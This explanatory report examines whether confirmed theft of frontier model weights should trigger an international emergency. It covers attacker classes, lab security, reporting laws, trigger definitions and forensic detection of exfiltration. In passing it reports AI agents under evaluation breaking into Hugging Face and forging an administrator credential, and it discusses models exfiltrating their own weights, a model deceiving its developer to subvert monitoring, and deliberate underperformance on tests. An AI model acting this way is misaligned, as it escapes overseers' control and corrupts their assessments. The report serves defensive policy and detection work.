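# Confirmed theft of frontier model weights as a trigger for an international emergency

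## What stolen weights give a thief, and what an emergency trigger is

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Some proposals for handling AI crises would have states act together as soon as they know that someone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at the time. In these proposals, the theft is an emergency trigger, meaning a condition agreed in advance that obliges the parties to respond once it is met. Whether this is sensible depends on what a thief would gain, how hard the theft is, and whether anyone could confirm it in time.

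### The file and its size

A language model predicts the next word of a text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training starts with random numbers in that series and adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well. The numbers then stay fixed, and the developer stores them in ordinary computer files.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has 1.8 trillion weights according to a widely repeated estimate that OpenAI has not confirmed. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they would take up about 3.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, also puts frontier models in the terabyte range. Sending 3.6 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take eight hours, and an intruder who sent only one megabyte per second to avoid notice would need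 about six weeks. RAND saw some advantage in the large size, because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. But rounding each weight to 4 bits would shrink the same model to 0.9 terabytes, usually with a modest loss of quality.

### What possession allows

The theft spares the thief the most expensive part of the work. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. Those figures are old, but making a model still costs vastly more than using one. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only computers and the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. An engineer can memorize the architecture and take it out of the building that way, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

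When customers use a model over the internet, the developer can screen their requests, keep records and close their accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers the same weakness in open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

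The holder can also make more copies, each as good as the first, and the developer cannot recall them. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to a limited circle, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating. In what seems to be the same incident, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the group had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off its access to the model.

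### What the thief still needs, and how fast the harm comes

A thief needs chips to run a stolen copy. The data-centre chips that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so holding a 3.6-terabyte model takes 45 of them, or a dozen for the 4-bit version, plus more for working space. The thief also needs serving software, which spreads the model over the chips and feeds it requests, and a few engineers who can get an unfamiliar model working without the developer's help. Serving software is publicly available, and chips can be rented. A state or a large technology company would have little trouble with any of this, but a small criminal group may well find it harder than the theft.

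Harms that need only a few running copies could therefore begin within days. Cyberattack is the clearest example. *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mythos was the first model Anthropic publicly judged too risky for general release. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days (flaws the software maker does not yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser during internal testing. A thief with such a model could search for similar flaws and use them before anyone repaired them.

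Codebreaking may belong in the same group. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that US officials disclosed in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. A thief who took only the weights would not have that software, but the model might rediscover the methods.

Other harms are slower. The thief needs thousands of chips to serve millions of users or run thousands of AI agents at once. Building a better successor takes longer still, because the weights contain the result of training but not the method. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe the method as know-how spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and say the weights reveal only some of it. They also report that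 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the thief can run a stolen model but not improve on it, the model loses value at roughly that pace.

How much a thief gains also depends on what anyone can download for free. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cites an evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, with Anthropic and OpenAI models released up to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. This suggests that a thief mostly gains time, perhaps only months. The gain is largest in the abilities where open models still lag, which in this evaluation included discovering flaws, the ability that made Mythos too risky to release.

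### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

The likelihood of a theft depends on who attempts it. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with all the means of the class below it. It then defined five levels of security for model weights, SL1 to SL5, according to the class of attacker each level could probably withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
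|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy opportunity (OC2) | One security specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies (OC4) | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million |
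| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | A thousand people with skills ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The boundary between SL3 and SL4 matters most for an international emergency, because the attacker beyond it is usually a state. RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords and bribery to armed break-in, and judged eight of them likely infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two higher ones. It based these judgements on interviews with 32 experts and on workshops. The experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do but much less about OC4 and OC5, so the upper half of the scale is less well supported. They did agree that insiders are a significant risk.

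The classes are defined by numbers of people, months and dollars, so none of them fits self-exfiltration well, where a model takes its own weights and there is no human thief. Anthropic included self-exfiltration and subsequent autonomous operation among the risk pathways it assessed in an earlier risk report. The possibility has become less remote since July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

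### Where the leading laboratories stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this assessment to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how well both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

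Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, since an outsider can hardly check whether a particular control works, and the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may depend on such details. But it gives little reason to rate either company at SL4. According to Faisal, Anthropic itself treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It added that no frontier developer meets that standard yet. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

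One test suggests that much smaller operations could get into some of OpenAI's systems. In July 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there into the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The team had three people, according to the title of CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and paid the researchers $6,500. A company may well protect its weights more carefully than its code, so the break-in does not settle OpenAI's level on RAND's scale. Still, SL3 security should withstand ten professionals working for months.

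Both companies are trying to guard against threats from insiders. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices into zones with separate access rules, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. The companies have so far been reluctant to accept all the drawbacks of stronger technical protection. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting what employees can see, and Mehta notes that such steps could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

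### Leaks, and no confirmed theft

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's full weights from its developer's own systems. Press coverage that month described such a theft as a possibility. The public record does include leaks. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

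The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to researchers who applied for it. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the model, somebody posted its weights for public download. The arguable case is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of it. In both cases outsiders already held the weights with the developer's permission, so neither leak tested the developer's own defences. Whether a trigger should cover such leaks is a matter of legal definition.

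Several intrusions did not reach the weights. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology, and the Mythos and Hacktron incidents followed in 2026. This record gives little reason to be confident that no theft has happened. According to RAND, most intrusions by capable, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore roughly what one would expect whether there had been no thefts or one or two well-executed ones.

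### The idea of an emergency trigger

Under several existing international agreements, a specified event triggers a duty for governments. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the organisation's director-general then decides whether it is one. A 1986 convention, adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a government to warn others of a nuclear accident whose fallout may cross a border. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty makes an armed attack on one member an attack on all, but leaves each ally a good deal of freedom over how to respond. These agreements differ in who decides that the event has occurred.

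Governments can act faster if they agree on the trigger and the response beforehand. If they wait for a crisis, they will bargain over whether it is one, and by then each will know whether it stands to gain or lose from the answer. For stolen weights, the agreed response might be to warn software makers, pool forensic evidence, look for large and unexplained use of AI chips, or put pressure on whoever holds the copy.

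Theft is a good candidate for the emergency trigger because weights have either left the developer's control or they have not. The main alternative is a threshold of dangerous capability, but capability rises by degrees, so experts can argue for months over whether a model has crossed the line. A theft also comes before the harm, because the thief must still find chips and get the model working. Its effects cross borders, since the copy can be in another country by the next morning and could find flaws in software used around the world.

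These advantages are real, but each is weaker in practice. A theft may be a discrete event and still go unnoticed. The interval before harm begins is useful only if someone discovers the theft during it. If the thief needs a few days to set up and the investigation starts after a year, the thief could have been using the model for nearly all of that time. The effects of a theft cross borders, but so do those of releasing an open-weight model with the same abilities, which a theft trigger would not cover. Once such a model was free to download, it would make little sense to continue an emergency over the stolen one.

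Anyone judging a case, whether a panel of experts or a council of states, will have to answer three questions: whether someone stole the weights, who did it and on whose behalf, and whether the response must wait until the second question is answered. Existing arrangements differ on the third. The World Health Organization can declare an emergency without finding anyone at fault, but allies must know who attacked a member before they come to its defence.

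## Defining the event that sets off the trigger

A theft of model weights happens in stages. Somebody gets into the systems that hold the weights, copies the files out, sets up the copy on other computers, runs it, and does harm with it. A rule could trigger the emergency at any of these stages. An earlier trigger gives governments more time, but they will more often meet over a false alarm.

### Five points at which a rule could take effect

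Unauthorised access is the earliest event that could set off the trigger. A developer may notice an intruder before any file has left, when closing a few accounts would still solve the problem. But many break-ins never reach the weights. A rule covering any unauthorised access to a frontier developer's systems or models would have applied to the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system, the Mythos incident and the Hacktron break-in. Governments that met over all three would probably have stopped taking the meetings seriously. Restricting the rule to the storage that holds the weights would help, but someone who reaches that storage may copy nothing, and a mistake in an employee's permissions could still count as an incident.

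Exfiltration, the copying of the weights out of the developer's systems, is the first stage that nobody can reliably reverse. The developer can observe it directly, but not the stages that follow, because those take place on other people's computers.

If the rule required possession by an outsider, someone would have to find the copy. This would confirm that the transfer succeeded, but it could take years because a careful thief has no reason to reveal the copy. Waiting for use has the same drawback, since a model running on private chips leaves few traces that outsiders can see. Harm is much easier to notice, but a hospital whose computers have stopped working may not know whether the attackers used the stolen model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

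As governments wait, they become surer that something bad has happened, but they may become less sure that it is connected to the missing weights. Exfiltration is therefore the most sensible point at which to trigger the emergency. Unauthorised access to the weights is a good reason to warn other governments, but too weak a reason to oblige them to act.

### What existing rules require

The closest thing to an official definition is in the rules for how developers report AI incidents to a public authority. The table compares the two American state laws and the European code that cover model weights.

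| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as finally amended | European Union: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | The same | Access to or transfer of weights or "associated assets" from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or the model itself |
| Must harm have followed? | Yes, death or bodily injury | Yes, death or bodily injury | Not on the Code's own wording, but the AI Act may require it |
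| Who reports to whom | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The company that signed the Code, to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it happened, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Five days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |

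The California wording comes from *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Because of the harm requirement, the law gives almost no early warning of theft. Suppose a developer discovers in March that its weights have been stolen, and the thief's first victim dies in September. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers that the theft led to the death, which it may never do. The 24-hour rule does not help either, because it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a "critical safety incident".

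SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An incident in which a model used deception to copy out its own weights could therefore be reportable at once, even though a spy's theft of the same files would not be.

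New York nearly adopted a different rule. An earlier version of the New York State Senate's bill listed "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. Developers would have had to report such an event within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed yet. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this wording was still in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise adopted much of the Californian text. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and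 Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition, which requires death or bodily injury. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York kept the shorter deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also notes higher penalties for repeated violations, up to $3 million compared with California's $1 million. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

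The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes much closer to what an emergency trigger needs. Companies that sign it promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include exfiltration of weights, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. But the deadlines apply to "serious incidents", which the EU's AI Act already defines by listing kinds of harm, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. A company that wanted to stay silent could argue that a theft with no known victim is only a near miss. It could also argue that the Code refers to breaches that the "involvement" of its model has led to, and that the model played no part in causing the breach if the thief got in with a stolen password. The text supports both arguments, though the drafters don't seem to have intended either. The Code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's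 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways.

Two bills in the U.S. Congress would drop the harm requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Moran in June, would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a theft of weights, an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, or signs that a model is trying to exfiltrate weights on its own. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) defines an AI safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of danger to life, health, property or the environment.

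None of these domestic reporting rules obliges one government to inform another. California's emergency office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign governments. The EU's AI Office at least receives reports on behalf of 27 states. An international trigger would also have to require national authorities to inform the other parties.

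### The Gomez framework and its ten tests

The fullest attempt to decide when an AI incident should become an international matter is by Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They started with 27 features of incidents, taken from AI regulation, incident databases and the practice of fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. An assessor applies the criteria in order:

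1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military uses?
3. Does the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, exfiltration of weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model? If so, it escalates at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe (level 4 of 5) or catastrophic (level 5)?
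6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country led to effects in others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The framework sorts each incident into one of three categories: "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or offering help, and "discard". The researchers took ten documented incidents and asked whether the framework would have escalated each one, at which step, and on what evidence. They also varied the facts to see when the answer would change.

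| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, xAI's model, made sexualised images of real people, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users, with about 500,000 a week at risk on ChatGPT alone | Escalate |
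| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used generated fake news | Escalate |
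| A network linked to Russian military intelligence seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues concluded that the framework worked reliably for severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI. It was less reliable for harm that builds up from many small cases. The Grok images and the psychological harm escalated on severity once the researchers grouped the individual cases, but neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's quantified descriptions. Those two results depend a good deal on judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

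None of the ten incidents was a theft of weights. The paper describes only the espionage campaign as escalating immediately, and none of the three conditions in criterion 3 obviously fits it. So the tests provide no direct evidence about the part of the framework that matters most here. A theft case might have exposed a problem with the order of the criteria. If a human thief copies the weights with a stolen password, the answer to the first question is arguably no, because AI did not cause the incident. Someone applying the framework literally would discard the theft before reaching the criterion written for it. The researchers clearly did not intend this, and they could avoid it by putting criterion 3 first.

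The argument for acting before harm occurs is stronger than the tests. Gomez and colleagues argue that early action is justified when three conditions hold together: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They cite the International Health Regulations as a precedent, since these require notification of even a single case of smallpox. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado illustrate the third condition with stolen weights. The developer can see that the files have left but not what happens to them afterwards, so waiting for confirmed harm may leave no time to intervene.

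A theft of frontier weights meets the first and third conditions fairly clearly, because some harms could begin within days, and the developer and the eventual victims each see only part of what happened. Whether it meets the second depends on the model. If anyone can already download an equally capable one, a theft adds little danger, and the comparison with smallpox fails. Criterion 3 doesn't exclude such models, so a trigger based on it would need a separate rule about which models count.

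Gomez and colleagues cite the wrong definition for reporting under SB 53. They write that exfiltration counts as a critical safety incident under section 1107(d)(1) only if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". SB 53 defines the term in two legal codes, and the reporting duty uses section 22757.11(d)(1) of the Business and Professions Code, which covers death and bodily injury but not property. Property appears in section 1107(c)(1) of the Labor Code, in a chapter on whistleblowers, where the definition mainly helps to determine which employees are protected. Developers therefore have to report even less than the paper suggests, which strengthens its criticism. The researchers are right that deception by a model is the only kind of incident on California's list that does not depend on harm.

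### Borderline cases

A thief may take less than the full file. SB 53 treats a "model weight" as a single number, so a lawyer could argue that stealing a few thousand of them is enough, or that only stealing the whole set is. Compression causes a similar dispute, because rounding each weight to 4 bits changes nearly every number in the file. The House bill's definition is better because it covers whatever is sufficient to reproduce the model, substantially reproduce it or use it. This clearly includes a compressed copy that runs and excludes a fragment that does nothing. The definition should also add up fragments stolen at different times, or a thief could take the model in pieces without setting off the trigger.

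Age alone should not exclude a model. A two-year-old system may still be better at finding software flaws than any model the public can download, especially if its developer never released it. The trigger should depend on how much a thief would gain over the best open-weight model, which for most old models will be little or nothing.

Theft of a fine-tuned derivative, a version trained further for a particular purpose, should count if theft of the original would. Derivatives keep most of the original's abilities, and some are more dangerous. Developers may keep internal versions that lack the training to refuse harmful requests, so a thief would not need to remove it. The European Commission's Code includes versions with few or no safety measures in its definition of a model. The earlier New York bill went further and treated a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model.

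Taking a copy of the weights home should count as theft even if the employee never passes it on, because the developer no longer controls the copy and nobody can prove that it hasn't been shared. A rule about unauthorised access could miss this case, since the employee may have been allowed to open the files. If investigators recover the drive and find no sign of further copying, governments can end the emergency quickly. The definition should also cover customers and researchers who leak weights they hold with permission, as happened with LLaMA and the Mistral model, because the danger is the same no matter whose security failed.

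The definition should also include self-exfiltration, as the EU Code and the House bill do. The trigger should depend on whether the weights left the systems that the developer controls, even if the episode began as a test. Developers deliberately provoke models into trying to escape, and a model that copies a dummy file inside a closed test system should not set off an emergency. But exempting everything that happens during a test would be too broad, because the exemption would have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

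A government may also seize weights, for instance from a data centre on its territory. The seizure may be legal there, so the word "unauthorised" does not make clear whether it counts. Seizure by a foreign state should count, since that state gains the same thing it would from a theft. Seizure by the developer's own government could alarm other countries just as much, but few states would sign an agreement that treated their lawful control over their own companies as an international emergency. The definition should probably exclude that case, even though this leaves a gap.

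The definition should exclude distillation, in which someone sends a model many questions, often through an ordinary customer account, and trains a different model on the answers. A thief who takes weights gets the complete model at once, whereas distillation usually produces an imperfect imitation, and the developer has some chance of noticing the traffic and closing the account. There is also no clear moment at which distillation has happened, because many developers train on some text that other models wrote, and it is a matter of degree when this becomes copying. Developers accused rivals of distillation in 2026, and if each such accusation could start an emergency, the trigger would no longer rest on a discrete event. Distillation can also transfer dangerous abilities, but governments could deal with that through rules on access to models.

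A thief could run a stolen model in private, train a new model on its answers and then delete the stolen copy. The new model would not contain the stolen weights, so it would be hard to recognise the theft from it. A trigger based on possession or use of the stolen weights might never take effect, even though exfiltration would already have occurred.

### Keeping "frontier" up to date

California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is simple, and developers know in advance whether a model will cross it. But if the computing needed for a given level of performance still halves about every eight months, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California enacted its law, would take about 3 × 10^25 in December 2026. A new model could therefore perform as well as a covered one and not be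 covered itself. Models above the threshold also stay covered after their capabilities become ordinary.

From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. The House bill would have the Secretary of Commerce set thresholds by regulation, based on capability or other measures, which is faster than amending the statute. Either method would be hard to use in an international agreement if every party had to consent to each change.

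A definition that compares a model with other models stays current as they improve. The AI Act contains one, which covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models, but a dangerous model could stop qualifying as soon as a rival overtook it. For theft, it works better to compare the model with those whose weights anyone can download. Under the European Commission's Code, a company's security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one of these. The same test would limit an emergency trigger to models that give a thief something new. The comparison should cover dangerous abilities one by one, because an overall score could hide a large lead in finding software flaws. Someone would also have to test the models before a theft, since governments could otherwise spend the first weeks of a crisis arguing over whether the stolen model qualified.

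### A sample clause

The following clause puts these choices together. Italics mark its weak points.

> A trigger event occurs when the weights of a listed model leave the systems that its developer controls, without the developer's permission or in breach of its conditions. A listed model is one that outperforms every openly published model on the agreed tests of at least one dangerous ability, or any version derived from such a model. The secretariat revises the list every three months and keeps it confidential. "Weights" means any files sufficient to run the model or substantially reproduce it, at any level of precision, and parts that leave within one year count together. It does not matter whether an outsider, an employee, a licensee or the model itself moved the weights, whether the movement began during a test, or whether anyone has used the copy. Seizure by a state other than the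 developer's home state is also a trigger event, but training a model on a listed model's answers is not. The home state warns the other parties within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that someone has gained unauthorised access to a listed model's weights. The parties' duty to respond begins when the panel finds it more likely than not that a trigger event has occurred.

Experts could disagree about whether an incomplete copy is "sufficient", particularly if the thief might be able to retrain the missing part. The one-year limit is arbitrary, and a capable intruder may stay undiscovered for longer. "Home state" is ambiguous for a company with headquarters in one country and data centres in several others. A government could also keep a transfer from counting as a "seizure" by pressing the company to hand over the weights voluntarily.

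The list of models is probably the weakest part of the definition. A model can be most valuable to a thief in the weeks after training, before anyone has tested it, so the secretariat would need the power to provisionally list the successor of a listed model. Tests go out of date as models improve, and a developer could make its model perform badly on them to avoid being listed. Publishing the list would show thieves which models to steal, but keeping it secret would prevent the public and states outside the agreement from checking whether an emergency was justified.

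Both standards of proof in paragraph 6 are also open to objection. The duty to warn depends on a government that may prefer not to look very hard for reasonable grounds. Under the duty to respond, a panel that declares emergencies at 51 percent confidence will be wrong in nearly half of those cases. That standard may be acceptable for warning software makers and sharing evidence, but it is much too low for sanctions. A treaty could set a higher standard for the harsher measures, but it would then take longer before anyone could use them.

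## Proving that the weights left the developer's systems

Under the sample clause, governments must respond once a panel finds it more likely than not that a listed model's weights have left the developer's systems. The panel would depend on traces that the exit left in those systems. Most exist only if somebody arranged beforehand to record them, and many expire.

A theft from Microsoft shows how little evidence may remain. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed strange activity in its email and alerted the company. Microsoft found that a hacking group it calls Storm-0558 was using a 2016 Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens, the digital passes that let a user into an account. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had got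 out, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer, and gave each one to a team. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how the key had got out and had found no sign of a break-in to its identity system.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) said that a crashed program had left a snapshot of its memory with the key inside, that the snapshot had ended up on a less protected network, and that the intruders had probably stolen it from there through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of this theft because of its retention policies. In March 2024 it added a correction saying that it had not found any snapshot containing the key.

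Microsoft could be sure that Storm-0558 had the key because the group sent forged tokens to Microsoft's own servers. A thief runs stolen weights on computers that the developer can't monitor, so Microsoft might never have learned of the theft if the group had taken a model instead.

### Access logs, file reads and traffic

Investigators usually start with access logs, which record which account opened which files and when. If the developer encrypts its stored weights, another log records each use of the decryption key. Together these logs can prove that a particular account obtained readable weights, but not who was using the account. Before the Hugging Face break-in, many of OpenAI's research systems shared one credential for Artifactory, an internal software store, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The credential alone could not show which AI agent had used it. Axios'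 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. In an access log, using such a credential can look like an administrator's ordinary work. Investigators can detect some forgeries by comparing the credentials in use with those issued, which is how Microsoft recognised forged tokens.

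Access logs are small enough to keep for years, but companies often don't. Microsoft dated the start of the email intrusion to May 15, 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) heard that it might have begun earlier, since standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

Storage systems can also record how much data each machine reads. If a machine has read all 3.6 terabytes of a model the size of GPT-4, it has received a full copy. Servers that run the model normally do this when they start, so a full read deserves closer attention if it was made by some other machine or if no restart explains it. Investigators must also check reads of other copies of the weights. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani et al., 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, lists backups, compressed versions and training checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Read records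 also miss weights taken from the memory of a server that had already loaded them. Because these records take up a lot of space on a busy system, companies tend to delete them sooner than access logs.

Neither kind of log shows that data left the developer's systems, so investigators turn to the network equipment's records of how much data each machine sent and to which address. A transfer of 3.6 terabytes to an unfamiliar address, soon after an unexplained read of the same size, would convince most investigators. A smaller or slower transfer is much harder to interpret, and encryption usually prevents anyone from checking what it contained. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple inspection can detect anomalies on servers that only answer users, because they send data in predictable formats, but that the load on these servers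 varies so much that normal fluctuations could hide an intruder's activity.

Summaries of traffic take little space and can be kept for years. Storing the contents takes far more, since a single busy connection of one gigabit per second carries 10.8 terabytes a day. Cloud companies commonly charge for outgoing data, so their billing records can show how much data left, though not what it contained. These records may survive after an intruder has deleted the technical logs. Staeves and colleagues note that usage and billing records may be the only evidence available when investigators cannot reach the system itself.

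### Memory, disks, chips and people

A memory image is a copy of everything in a computer's working memory, including running programs, open connections and sometimes keys. Working memory empties when the machine loses power, so responders have to make the image before anyone restarts it. A disk image is a copy of the machine's storage. It may reveal an archive of weights on a machine that should not have one, or the programs that created the archive. An image of a server that runs the model is less helpful, since the weights are supposed to be there. Evidence on disk can also disappear, because modern drives often clear deleted files within a short time and a temporary cloud machine may vanish after minutes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes intruders working from many such short-lived environments. OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised Artifactory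 system when it took the system offline on July 5, 2026.

Hardware attestation checks the software that a machine loads. A chip measures the software at startup and signs the result with a built-in key, and a verifier compares the measurement with the approved version. A match is good evidence that nobody replaced the software before the machine started, but it does not rule out a flaw in the approved software or a theft by someone entitled to use it. Some Nvidia chips have a related feature that blocks unauthorised firmware. Brown and colleagues consider it promising but add that not all servers have such protection. Signed measurements can be kept indefinitely, but if the system made none on a given day, nobody can create one for that day later.

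Staff and visitor records include badge readings, camera footage, guest lists and notes of equipment entering or leaving. They show who was near the machines and when, which matters most if somebody carried the weights out on a drive. They seldom show what was on the drive, and an intruder working from another country does not appear in them. Companies may keep badge readings for years but often record over camera footage within weeks.

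### Recomputing a model's answers

A developer can block most connections between its servers and the outside world, but it still has to send answers to customers. An intruder who controlled a server could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed checking for this by recomputing a sample of the answers on a separate, trusted server.

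At each step of an answer, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers. A starting value, called a seed, determines the whole sequence of random numbers, so anyone with the same model, question, settings and seed can work out which tokens the server should have picked. In the proposed system, a secure log stores the questions, answers and seeds, and the trusted server checks a random selection of the answers. It processes each finished answer in one pass and checks all the tokens together, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing the answer again.

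The two servers sometimes produce different tokens even when nothing is wrong. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them up, so when two tokens are nearly tied, either can be chosen. *DiFR* (2025), a companion paper, develops ways of checking answers despite this noise. Rinberg and colleagues score each token by how plausibly noise could explain it. A token with a low score counts as suspicious, or as dangerous if the model also ranked it far down its list of candidates.

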